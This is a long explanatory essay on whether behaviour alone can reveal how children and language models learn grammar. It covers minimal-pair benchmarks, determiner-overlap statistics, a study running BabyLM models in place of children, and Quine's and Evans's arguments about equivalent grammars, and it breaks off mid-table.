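# Can the inner mechanisms of language models and of children's language learning be studied through behaviour alone?

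## What is being asked, and what counts as evidence

Children learn their first language within a few years, from a limited amount of speech and mostly without grammar lessons. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to produce fluent text by predicting words across large bodies of writing. Nobody can yet fully explain how either kind of learning works. Researchers therefore infer what a child or a model has learned mainly from what it produces and how it responds to tests. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this evidence can reveal about the underlying processes.

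In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) argue for relying on behaviour. They observe that the inner mechanisms of both children and language models are "poorly understood", for very different reasons. Researchers can run few drastic experiments on children. They can change a model's training text and network design as they please, and have done so, but this has not produced a complete theory. External behaviour, meaning what children say and what models do, therefore "remains the primary source of data for assessing their linguistic capacities".

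*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, points out that engineers design the training procedure, and so specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

It is easy to read more into the Pennsylvania argument than it contains. The claim that behaviour is the main evidence at present could become false with better instruments. The claim that behaviour is the only evidence is much stronger, and for models it is plainly wrong, since anyone with a copy of a network can record and alter the numbers inside it. The claim that behaviour is sufficient to establish the mechanism is about inference and has little to do with which instruments exist, so someone could believe that behaviour is all we will ever have and still deny that it is enough.

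Vázquez Martínez and Yang claim only that behaviour is the main evidence of a learner's capacities, meaning what it can do, and their word "remains" limits the claim to the present. Their results are limited in the same way. When a sample of speech passes their statistical test, they conclude that it is "consistent with a productive grammar", meaning one that combines words by a general rule. Other systems might be consistent with the same sample. They write that it is unclear why some of the models they tested did well and others did not.

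Even the modest claim needs an unstated premise. We lack a complete theory of what happens inside a network, but the inside may still yield useful data. Behaviour should come first only if this partial evidence is currently less informative about linguistic capacities than behaviour is.

### Competence and performance

Since long before language models, linguists have argued about what behavioural evidence can show, usually in terms that come from Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with unlimited memory and unbroken attention. Real speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence.

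A speaker can know a grammatical rule and still misapply it, or produce correct sentences without knowing the rule. For example, an adult who knows English well may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" because the singular "cabinet" stands next to the verb, and may correct the mistake a moment later.

Conversely, someone can produce a correct phrase without knowing the rule. Clark (1974), in *Performing without competence*, described a boy who would insert all or part of the utterance he had just heard, unchanged, into his own, as if to avoid building a whole sentence from scratch. Imagine that such a boy hears an adult say "The keys are on the table" and replies "The keys are on the table too". His verb agrees with its subject, but only because he copied both from the adult. Anyone who read only the boy's line in a transcript might wrongly conclude that he knows the rule of agreement.

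Despite this gap, Chomsky held that the linguist, like the child, has to work out the underlying rules "from the data of performance", because there is nothing else to start from. But he denied that observed use is the subject matter of linguistics. He was also cautious about relying on speakers' reports of their own competence, since these may be wrong.

Linguists disagree about how wide the gap is between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and the speaker's use of it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that linguists in Chomsky's tradition consider the gap substantial, while in many other theories knowledge is much closer to use. If those other theories are right, behaviour is a fairly direct guide to competence.

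It is also unclear what the distinction means for a model, since a network does not get tired or become distracted by events around it. Millière suggests that a closer analogue is a network in which several internal circuits compete to influence the output. Such a network may be able to carry out a computation that its output does not always reflect.

### How a model scores a sentence

The most common tests of a model's grammar use probabilities, so it helps to know where these come from. A typical language model receives a stretch of text, passes it through many layers of computation, and ends with an output layer that assigns a score to every word or word piece in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the network's internal settings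 so that the error would be smaller if the same context returned. (Some models fill in a blank from the words on both sides instead.)

The probability of a whole sentence, its string probability, is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂)

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "The moon emerges" as a toy example. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

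| | "The moon emerges" | "The moon emerge" |
|---|---|---|
| "The" at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "moon" after "The" | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Last word after "The moon" | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 0.0000001 | 0.000000005 |

The grammatical sentence is twenty times as probable as the ungrammatical one, and the whole difference comes from the last word. The product of the word probabilities shrinks quickly as a sentence gets longer, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The negative logarithm of a probability is called surprisal.

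A low string probability does not mean that a sentence is ungrammatical. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is very improbable, yet English speakers accept its grammar. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". This is probably because people write about one moon far more often than about several, and the model's probabilities reflect what people write about as well as how they write it.

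Minimal pairs are meant to deal with this. Each consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not, such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the two sentences share nearly all their words and, ideally, their meaning, most influences on probability other than grammar should cancel out. The moon example shows that a one-letter difference does not guarantee this, because "The moon emerge" reads most naturally as an error in a sentence about one moon rather than several.

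The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs covering 12 areas of grammar. A model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing would score about 50%. For the human baseline, 20 paid volunteers each judged five pairs from every set. Individually they agreed with the benchmark's answers about 89% of the time, and their pooled answers agreed 96% of the time. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that each person saw 335 pairs while each model is tested on all 67,000, which arguably makes the pooled figure the better baseline.

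BLiMP is also a regular part of BabyLM, a research challenge that began in 2023. Commercial models train on trillions of words, far more than any child hears, which makes them hard to compare with children. BabyLM limits entrants to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that a child has heard roughly 50 million words by the age of five. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the fourth challenge, describes the standard 100-million-word collection, which includes about 28 million words of child-directed speech. Most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and adult conversation.

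Much of the scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to two pieces of text. GPT-BERT, the strongest entry that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

The word limits make the models' exposure to language look somewhat closer to a child's than it is. A model may go through its text up to ten times, so one in the larger track can process a billion words in total. A child hears each sentence once, though Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that children may keep learning from their memory of it.

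### From the outside in

Speech and probabilities are two of several kinds of evidence, which run from what anyone can overhear to what only instruments can detect.

| | From a child | From a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Recorded speech | Generated text |
| Judgement | Saying whether a sentence sounds right | Answering a question about whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Graded response | How long the child looks at a picture or scene | The probability of each word |
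| Internal state | Brain recordings | Activations, the numbers that pass between layers |

Production is plentiful and natural, but it shows only what the speaker happened to say. Judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical can cover sentences that nobody would utter by chance, and linguists rely on them heavily with adults, but they work badly with both children and language models. Vázquez Martínez and Yang note that young children cannot give reliable judgements about language. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have the same knowledge of sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

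Graded responses can be measured without asking anyone for an opinion. Adults take longer to read words that are hard to predict from what came before, and a model's surprisal predicts those reading times fairly well, so the two can be compared in adults. Infants cannot read, so researchers have to measure where they look and for how long, and there is no fixed way to convert looking time into the probability of a word.

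Researchers' access to language models and to children differs most at the innermost level. A researcher can record every activation in a small model, change one, and see how the output changes. Brain recordings from children are far coarser, and researchers are not permitted to alter a child's brain to see what changes. Recordings alone also don't explain how a system works. Barez and colleagues distinguish locating information inside a network from showing how the network's computations use it to produce behaviour, which usually requires an intervention.

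The probability a model gives to a word is close to the point on this scale where external behaviour stops. It comes from the model's output layer but doesn't appear in the text that a user reads. Vázquez Martínez and Yang, who compare how models and two-year-olds choose between "the" and "a", treat such probabilities as "direct behavioral evidence". Barez and colleagues define behavioural study as studying inputs and outputs while treating the model as a black box. This definition doesn't specify whether the output is the chosen word or the whole set of probabilities from which it was chosen.

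The wider reading of "behaviour", which includes a model's output probabilities, seems better. We could estimate the probability that a model continues "The moon" with "emerges" by drawing the next word a million times, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and counting. The probability describes what the model is disposed to produce, and reading it off the output layer saves the counting. Chomsky, too, listed dispositions to respond alongside observed use, as evidence about the mind rather than as the thing to be explained. On this reading, everything the model computes before the output layer counts as internal. A child's looking also counts as behaviour, since anyone with a camera can see it.

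The comparison is still unequal, because researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to every possible next word but hear only the one word a child says. They cannot repeat the same conversation with a two-year-old enough times to estimate the child's probabilities. Millière reports that some critics reject probability measurements because researchers cannot obtain the equivalent from people.

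### Three views

One view is that behaviour is the main evidence about both children and language models, and that careful tests of it can support conclusions about what they know. Vázquez Martínez and Yang take this approach, using statistical measures designed to distinguish knowledge of a general rule from memory of particular phrases.

Others hold that behavioural tests, however good they become, cannot show which mechanism produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that two models can respond identically while one relies on robust features of its input and the other on brittle shortcuts.

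Another view is that a model could behave like a child without explaining how children learn language. Millière describes one such argument, by the philosopher Gabe Dupre, that even a full account of how a model reaches human-like performance would not show that people reach it in the same way.

Researchers disagree about what they can conclude when a learner fails a test and when it passes one. They also disagree about how much they gain by looking inside models, and by studying children using evidence other than their words and choices.

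## The case for behaviour as the main evidence

The argument for studying language models through behaviour draws on what researchers have achieved by studying young children this way for decades. They mostly record children talking at home and count what the children say. They estimate a child's vocabulary from the words the child produces. They use errors such as "foots" and "goed", which a child can hardly have copied from an adult, to work out when the child learned a rule.

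Speaking naturally is also easier for a child than doing a laboratory task. Vázquez Martínez and Yang point out that children learn the English plural by about the age of two, but do not reliably pass the best-known test of it, in which they give the plural of an invented word such as "wug", until first grade.

Nobody has a complete record of what any child has heard, so when a two-year-old says "the dog", a researcher cannot tell whether the child built the phrase or repeated it. The same problem arises with the largest language models, because companies usually keep their training text secret. Vázquez Martínez and Yang avoid this problem by calculating what a sample of speech would look like if the speaker combined words by a general rule, then comparing the real sample with that. The calculation needs no access to the speaker's past or to anything inside the speaker, so it works equally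 for a child, a parent, a chimpanzee or a language model. Most of the research behind it concerns the English words "the" and "a".

### Correct speech and stored speech

In 1973 the psychologist Roger Brown proposed that a child has acquired a form, such as the plural ending, once the child produces it correctly in at least 90% of the places where adult grammar requires it. Researchers have since applied this criterion to many languages. By Brown's criterion, English-speaking children master "the" and "a" almost as soon as they start using them. In 1986 Virginia Valian examined the speech of six children aged between two and two and a half. All six put their determiners (the class of words that includes "the", "a" and "my") in the right place. They never used a determiner alone or two in a row, as in "kick the my ball".

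However, correct speech can come from memory. Tomasello (2000), in *Do young children have adult syntactic competence?*, argued that most of children's early competence is item-based, made up of particular words and phrases and growing piece by piece. A child who has memorized "in a minute" and "kick the ball" whole will use both determiners correctly without knowing any rule for them. A child who has learned two phrases with a slot to fill, "That's a ___" for naming things and "On the ___" for saying where they are, will do the same.

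Pine and Martindale had already proposed a stricter measure, overlap, in *Syntactic categories in the speech of young children* (1996). It takes the nouns that a speaker uses with "the" or "a" and measures the share used with both. A child who says "a dog", "the dog", "a sock" and "the plant" has used three nouns, one of them with both determiners, so the overlap is 33%. If children treat "the" and "a" as members of one category, a child who learns to say "a sock" should also be able to say "the sock", and overlap should be fairly high.

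Of the nouns that a child uses with "a" or "the", the share used with both is called overlap. In recordings of young children, it is usually between 20% and 40%. Pine and Martindale compared seven children with their caregivers and found that the children's overlap was lower at first. They concluded that the children's knowledge of determiners was narrower than an adult's. Other researchers took low overlap as a sign that young children have no general rule for determiners.

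### Why a speaker with a rule also shows low overlap

In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, Yang (2013) replied that a speaker with a perfectly general rule should show low overlap too. Only 25% of the singular nouns in the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed American English, appear with both determiners. That is less than in the speech of some two-year-olds, although the professional writers in the corpus presumably know how to use determiners.

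Part of the explanation is that most nouns in any sample are rare, and a noun that occurs once can occur with only one determiner. Nouns also tend to occur more often with one determiner than the other, for reasons unrelated to grammar. For example, people say "the bathroom" far more often than "a bathroom", but "a bath" more often than "the bath".

Suppose that a speaker uses a noun k times and picks its favourite determiner each time with probability b, regardless of earlier choices. The chance that all k uses have the favourite is b^k. The chance that all of them have the other determiner is (1 − b)^k. In every remaining case the noun has appeared with both, so the chance of overlap is

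1 − b^k − (1 − b)^k

In a billion-word corpus of American English, nouns appear with their most frequent determiner 82% of the time on average. With b set to 0.82, the formula gives these values.

| Times the noun occurs | Chance that it occurs with both determiners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 0.547 |
| 10 | 0.863 |

Even if a speaker can use a noun with both "a" and "the", a noun that appears four times has only slightly more than an even chance of appearing with both. Across ten samples of speech and writing, Yang found that the average number of uses per noun predicted this overlap almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.986. Overlap by itself therefore mostly measures how often a person uses each noun.

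The full test extends this reasoning to a whole sample, with S combinations of a determiner and a noun and N different nouns. It relies on Zipf's law, a regularity in word counts across languages: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The noun of rank r then makes up this share of the sample:

p = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

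If the speaker combines nouns and determiners freely, apart from the average preference b, the chance that this noun appears with both determiners somewhere in the sample is

1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)^S − (1 − bp)^S + (1 − p)^S

Here (1 − (1 − b)p)^S is the chance that the noun never appears with its less favoured determiner, and (1 − bp)^S is the chance that it never appears with its favourite. Both terms include the case in which the noun never appears at all, so subtracting them removes that case twice, and the formula adds it back once as (1 − p)^S. The expected overlap for the sample is the average of the formula's value over all N nouns.

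In a sample of 20 combinations and five nouns, with b at 0.82, the most common noun should occur about nine times and has an 81% chance of appearing with both determiners. The rarest should occur about twice and has a 21% chance. The average chance across the five nouns is 44%, so an observed overlap of about 40% would give a researcher no reason to doubt that the speaker had a rule.

Yang applied an earlier version of the test, which needs only S and N, to nine samples of early child speech and to the Brown Corpus. The expected and observed values agreed closely, scoring 0.977 on a scale where 1 means they are identical (95% confidence interval 0.925 to 0.993).

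Yang then simulated a child with no rule, who stored every pair of determiner and noun in 1.1 million utterances that adults had addressed to children, and retrieved the pairs in proportion to their frequency. For each real sample, he drew the same number of pairs from this store, and repeated the draw a thousand times. The simulated child showed significantly less overlap than the real one in all nine cases. Yang argued that if a child mixed a rule with retrieval, the overlap should fall between the two predictions, whereas the real children's overlap matched the prediction for the rule alone.

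It also matters that a speaker can fail this test. Researchers taught Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee, about 125 signs of American Sign Language, and he produced thousands of combinations such as "more" or "give" followed by another sign. With so few signs and so many combinations, a speaker with a rule should have shown very high overlap, but Nim's overlap was well below the expected values.

Yang's simulation is good evidence against the idea that children only replay whole phrases. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they use frames such as "That's a ___" and "On the ___". Many of the same nouns fit into both frames, so a child using them would produce plenty of overlap.

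### Rival analyses

In *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) accepted that sample size distorts overlap but thought that Yang's approach hid a real difference. They used the Manchester Corpus, which has 34 hours of recordings of each of 12 English children, aged about two to three, talking with their mothers. A mother knows many more nouns than her child, and the extra ones are mostly rare, which lowers her overlap. The mothers' overlap averaged 68% for nouns their children also used and 35% for nouns their children did not use.

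Pine and colleagues therefore matched each child and mother noun by noun. If a child had used "dog" with a determiner four times, the researchers drew four uses of "dog" at random from the mother's speech. They divided the recordings into five phases by how many different nouns the child had used so far. The children's overlap ranged from 28% to 34% across the phases and the mothers' from 45% to 49%. The researchers also followed a fixed set of nouns over time. The children's overlap on these nouns rose from 37% to 50%, while their mothers' stayed at 51%.

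They also objected to a version of Yang's calculation that he had circulated in 2010. Some of his recordings ran to the age of five, when no theory predicts a difference from adults. The most common nouns in the children's speech also followed a flatter curve than Zipf's law, so the formula may predict too little overlap, and a narrow speaker could then pass the test. The formula also lowers the predicted overlap by giving every noun some chance of never occurring, although N counts only nouns that did occur.

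Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) attribute the gap between children and mothers to adults talking more. This explains the difference in raw overlap, but it cannot explain the gap that remains after Pine and colleagues equalise the number of uses.

Pine and colleagues themselves raise a better reply, which is that children may use their nouns in a narrower range of situations than adults do. A child who plays with one toy dog all morning has good reason to say "the dog" every time, while four uses drawn at random from a mother's recordings probably come from different conversations. Pine and colleagues find this a plausible explanation for the gap between children and adults, but a less plausible one for the rise in the children's own scores within a year.

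Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *The Emergence of an Abstract Grammatical Category in Children's Early Speech*, replaced overlap with a statistical model of the speaker. They treated each noun as a weighted coin that lands on "the" or "a". A child can learn a noun's weight from hearing that noun, or infer it from how nouns are used in general. The model estimates how much the child relies on each source. For 16 of the 27 children, the recordings were too sparse to give a usable estimate.

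The clearest result came from the Speechome recordings, which capture nearly 70% of one child's waking hours between nine and 25 months. That child's reliance on general knowledge started low and rose quickly at around 24 months. In other recordings, several older children came to rely on it less, perhaps because they stopped overgeneralising with phrases such as "a sky". The early rise supports the view that children start with particular phrases, but the strong evidence comes from a single child.

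In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024) applied a simpler criterion to more children. They recorded 64 children at home for 90 minutes every four months, from 14 to 58 months of age. They counted a child as productive once he or she had used at least two different nouns with both "the" and "a" in a session. All but one of the children met this criterion, on average at about 30 months, some nine months after they first used a determiner.

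Part of that delay is probably due to how little the children said in the earlier sessions. When the researchers cut each child's first productive session down to the largest number of determiners in any earlier session, the child met the criterion in only 20% of the simulations. They emphasise that this is still higher than the rate in the earlier sessions, which was zero. But it also means that children who were already productive would usually have failed the test if they had used as few determiners as before.

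Vázquez Martínez and Yang raise a different objection, that a child could have memorised two nouns with both determiners from speech that nobody recorded. Alhama and colleagues tried to address this by training a language model on all the parents' speech. Because they knew everything in its training data, they could be sure that some of the combinations it predicted were not in that data. The model became productive at about the same age as the children whose sentences it completed, with a correlation of 0.71. Alhama and colleagues state that they are not trying to describe the steps by which children learn.

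The two sides of this dispute agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Pine and colleagues note that most theories of gradual learning allow children some productivity from very early on, so Yang's evidence against pure repetition does not refute them. The remaining question is how general a child's first rule is, and the answer may vary with the language and the piece of grammar. Aguado-Orea (2022), in *Estimations of child linguistic productivity controlling for vocabulary and sample size*, compared children with their parents on present-tense verb endings. The two Spanish-speaking children were less productive than their parents, though they became more productive over time, while the four English-speaking children were about as productive as theirs.

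### Putting a model in the child's place

Vázquez Martínez and Yang extend this work to language models by having each model choose determiners in place of a child. They call the method Contextual Alternative Choice. They take every place in the Manchester Corpus where one of the 12 children said "the" or "a" before a singular noun. At each place, they give the model the child's sentence with the determiner left open, preceded by as much of the session's earlier transcript as the model can take in. They then calculate the probability the model assigns to "the" and to "a", counting "an" as a form of "a".

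If a model fills in blanks, researchers replace the determiner with a blank and read off the probability of each of the two determiners. If the model instead predicts text from left to right, they score the whole sentence with each determiner in turn.

Every model therefore handles the same nouns as the child, the same number of times and in the same conversations. This is a closer match than researchers can arrange between a child and a mother. But the topic and phrasing are already set for the model, so the method isolates one small choice from the rest of speaking.

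Because the model supplies probabilities, the researchers can calculate its expected overlap without sampling any words. If a noun occurs three times and the model gives "the" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of "the" all three times is 0.09 and the chance of "a" all three times is 0.04, so the chance that the noun appears with both is 0.87.

Speakers have to know more about determiners than that they combine freely with nouns. "A dog" and "the dog" are both grammatical, but usually only one of them fits a given conversation. To measure this, Vázquez Martínez and Yang use the transitional probability of reference, a statistic that Gleitman and Yang introduced in 2022. It applies where one person uses a noun with a determiner and the other person then uses the same noun. It is the share of such cases in which the second speaker changes the determiner.

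Their paper illustrates it with four exchanges. In two of them, the child keeps the mother's determiner. One mother mentions "the dog" and her child answers "The dog won't stand up properly", and another offers to make "a gate" and her child reports "Found a gate". In the other two, the child changes the determiner. A mother asks whether her child has ever had "an itch" and the child replies "That's the itch over there", and another asks what happens in "the carwash" and her child says "Train's had a carwash". The determiner changes in two of the four exchanges, so the value is 0.5.

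The researchers took their baseline from conversations between adults, who changed the determiner in 21.5% of 1,615 cases. They assumed that people need to introduce new things and return to old ones about as often in one conversation as in another, so a child who uses determiners as adults do should change them at about the same rate.

### What the children and the models did

The 12 children passed both tests, as did their mothers. The children's average overlap was 0.251, compared with an expected 0.242, and they changed determiners at a rate of 0.226, compared with the adult baseline of 0.215.

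Vázquez Martínez and Yang then ran 45 models, most of them BabyLM baselines and entries, and a few well-known older models such as GPT-2. They counted a model as passing a test if its average over the 12 conversations did not differ significantly from the benchmark. The table shows a selection. Agreement is how often the child used the determiner to which the model assigns the higher probability.

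| Speaker | Training text (words) | Overlap | Expected overlap | Rate of change | Agreement with child | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | – | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.226 | – | Both |
| Mothers | – | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.200 | – | Both |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 100 million | 0.314 | 0.287 | 0.225 | 87% | Both |
| roberta-base | 30 billion | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.239 | 85% | Both |
| t5-base | 156 billion | 0.347 | 0.304 | 0.239 | 85% | Rate of change only |
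| GPT-BERT (causal-focus) | 100 million | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 90% | Overlap only |
| ltgbert-10m-2024 | 10 million | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.433 | 64% | Overlap only |
| BabyBERTa-2 | 5 million | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.497 | 58% | Overlap only |

Thirty models passed the overlap test. Four of these, including BabyBERTa-2, did so only because they chose "a" almost everywhere, which leaves 26 genuine passes. Several of the 26 had trained on just 10 million words, roughly what a child of this age has heard. (Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate 10 to 20 million words for the Manchester children, of which perhaps 5 to 10 million count, since infants spend most of their first year learning the sounds.)

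Only two models, ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base, passed both tests. Most of the models trained on 10 million words changed determiners much too often. ltgbert-10m-2024 changed them 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. It combined "the" and "a" freely with nouns but showed little ability to choose the one that fit the conversation.

GPT-BERT agreed with the children on 90% of their choices, more than any other model in the study, but it failed on the rate of change. Vázquez Martínez and Yang conclude that scoring a model by its preferred answers, as minimal-pair benchmarks do, is not a rigorous test of adult-like knowledge.

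The evidence here doesn't fully support the conclusion. The model's rate was 0.247, and it failed the test with a p-value of 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test treats the adult baseline as exact, but that figure is based on 1,615 cases and is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. If the test allowed for this, the model would probably pass. The models with rates near 0.43 are much better evidence that free combination and sensitivity to conversation are separate abilities.

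### What a pass is worth

The four models that always used "a" reveal a flaw in the overlap test. Researchers now measure the preference b from the same sample they are testing. If a speaker never varies, b is 1, the formula predicts no overlap, and the speaker shows none and passes. A child who had memorised one determiner for each noun would pass in the same way. Yang's 2013 version would have detected both cases because it used only the sample size and the number of nouns.

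The current test can still detect uneven speakers. Suppose a speaker used every noun ten times, and half of the nouns each appeared with only one determiner while the rest had a 64–36 split. The average preference, b, would be 0.82, as in ordinary English. The formula would give an expected overlap of 86%, but the speaker's actual overlap would be about 49%. A pass is therefore informative only if b is also close to its normal value, as it was for the Manchester children, who averaged 0.834.

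A different weakness of the rate of change is that it measures how often speakers change determiners but not whether they do so in the right places. In the four exchanges above, a child who made the wrong choice every time would have switched to "a dog" and "the gate" and kept "an itch" and "the carwash", which is also two changes in four. A model could match the adult rate by switching at random about one time in five. Checking agreement with the child's actual choices guards against this, and the two models that passed both tests did well on this measure, so the measures are more convincing together than separately.

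Two values can be "not significantly different" because they are the same or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal a difference. With only 12 conversations, a significance test can miss even a sizeable gap. This creates the wrong incentive, since collecting less data makes it easier for every speaker to pass.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the data rule out anything larger. To do this, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin. The published figures are detailed enough to try this for overlap.

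| Speaker | Average gap between observed and expected overlap | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.009 | −0.016 to 0.035 |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 0.027 | −0.003 to 0.057 |
| roberta-base | 0.031 | 0.000 to 0.062 |

With a margin of 0.05, the children pass and the two successful models fail. With a margin of 0.03, the children fail too. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about language that cannot be derived from statistics, but Yang's simulated memoriser can help guide it. The margin should be clearly smaller than the difference between the predictions of a rule and those of pure retrieval, because otherwise a pass would not distinguish one from the other.

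An average gap near zero can also hide errors in both directions. The four children with the most recorded speech all fell below their expected overlap, while most of the children with less speech came out above theirs. Carl, who had the most, scored 0.386 against an expected 0.494. This doesn't show that Carl lacked a rule, because the mother of another child, Dominic, fell even further short, with 0.282 against 0.417. The formula seems to fit individual speakers only roughly, even though the averages match closely.

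Failing the overlap test is also hard to interpret. Every model that failed it showed more overlap than expected, but a model that only repeated stored phrases would show less.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang acknowledge two further limits. First, the Manchester recordings are part of the standard BabyLM training text, so many of the models had probably been trained on the same conversations used to test them. This does little to weaken the main result, because neither of the two models that passed both tests had been trained on the recordings, and most of the models that had been still failed on the rate of change. Second, running the 45 models took about 14 days, and the researchers did not test any with a billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about the large systems that the public uses.

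With these reservations, the study supports conclusions about knowledge without looking inside any of the networks. The children's choices are spread across nouns roughly as they would be if the children followed a general rule, and they respond to the conversation about as often as adults do. Most of the small models have something like the general rule but lack the sensitivity to conversation.

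Researchers can even learn something about causes from behaviour. Two of the models, ltg-bert-bnc and ltg-bert-babylm, have the same design and number of parameters, and both trained on 100 million words for about the same length of time, but the text was different. The model trained on the British National Corpus, a general collection of British writing and speech, changed determiners at a rate of 0.225, while the one trained on the BabyLM collection did so at 0.314 and failed. One pair of models is limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. It does not show what either network computes when it chooses between "the" and "a".

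## The case that behaviour leaves the mechanism open

Two speakers could make the same choices between "the" and "a" for different reasons, and a toy grammar shows how little their sentences might reveal about the difference. In the rules below, S stands for a sentence, the arrow means "can consist of" and the vertical bar means "or".

S → aS | a

S → Sa | a

Under the rule S → aS | a, a sentence is either a single "a" or an "a" followed by a shorter sentence. Under S → Sa | a, the extra "a" comes after the shorter sentence. Both rules produce exactly the sentences "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, but the first gives "aaa" the structure [a [a [a]]] and the second gives it [[[a] a] a]. No list of sentences, however long, could show which rule someone had used. Linguists call such grammars extensionally equivalent, meaning they produce the same outputs but may work differently inside.

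### Quine and the Danish schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books. One book draws on the old Latin grammarians and the other on the linguist Otto Jespersen, but the two systems allow the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine reserved "guide" for rules that speakers know and can state. By that standard no rules guide native speakers, apart from a few left over from school.

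Chomsky and his followers believed that native speakers follow rules they cannot state. If so, when two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, one can be right and the other wrong, depending on which one speakers follow. Quine accepted that speakers must have some unconscious habit for building sentences, since they can produce an unlimited number of them. But he asked what evidence could show that the habit takes the form of one set of rules rather than an equivalent set. English speakers obey every correct grammar of English in the sense that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies, without knowing it.

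Suppose that two grammars allow the same sentences, but one divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Quine objected to asking speakers which division is right, because we do not yet understand the question ourselves. He argued that a claim about the right division makes sense only if it is linked to what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances. Their judgements about which sentences are acceptable cannot distinguish the two grammars, but Quine suggested that speakers might also be willing to make some transformations or inferences and not others.

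English offers plenty of evidence like this. Speakers can turn "She looked up the chimney" into "Up the chimney she looked", but they cannot turn "She looked up the number" into "Up the number she looked". This suggests that "up the chimney" is a unit and "up the number" is not, even though the two original sentences seem to have the same pattern.

This argument depends on a preference for simple explanations as well as on what speakers accept. Two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences must both allow "Up the chimney she looked" and exclude "Up the number she looked". But a grammar with the right units can cover these cases with one general rule about moving a unit to the front, while its rival may need a list of exceptions.

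Quine saw a difficulty with relying on simplicity to choose a grammar. If only one manageable grammar fits a language, linguists can choose it for convenience without claiming anything about speakers' minds. The claim about minds matters only if several quite different grammars are about equally simple, and then simplicity cannot decide between them. Quine thought that several such grammars were likely to exist, since mathematicians often find different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems.

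Chomsky replied in later work that choosing between grammars is an ordinary scientific problem. Every theory goes beyond the data that support it, and a linguist who cannot decide between two grammars should look for more data. Some of these could come from other languages. If all children are born with the same capacity for language, an English-speaking child's grammar must be one that this capacity can produce, and facts about Japanese can help show what it can produce.

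The two men agreed more than this exchange suggests. Quine wrote that he could be persuaded that speakers have one particular grammar in mind, once linguists made clear what would count as evidence for it. Neither thought a list of acceptable sentences would settle the question.

### One hundred sentences or twenty words

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the kind of evidence Quine had asked for. In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), Evans described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", the two together mean that John is bald. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains the example in detail.

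One speaker might store the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might know what the 20 words mean and that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Once both have mastered the language, they give all 100 sentences the same meanings.

Evans thought the two speakers differed in what caused their behaviour. The speaker with the list has 100 internal states, one for each sentence. The speaker who knows the words has 20 states, two of which combine each time she understands a sentence, so each state helps to explain how she responds to ten sentences.

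This difference shows up in how people learn a language and how they lose it. Suppose that each speaker has heard and understood only ten sentences, which together use every name and every predicate once. The speaker who learns words can work out the other 90 if she can tell which word is the name. The speaker who learns sentences has to hear the rest. Now suppose that both have mastered the language and each then forgets one thing.

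| | Speaker who stores sentences | Speaker who knows words |
|---|---|---|
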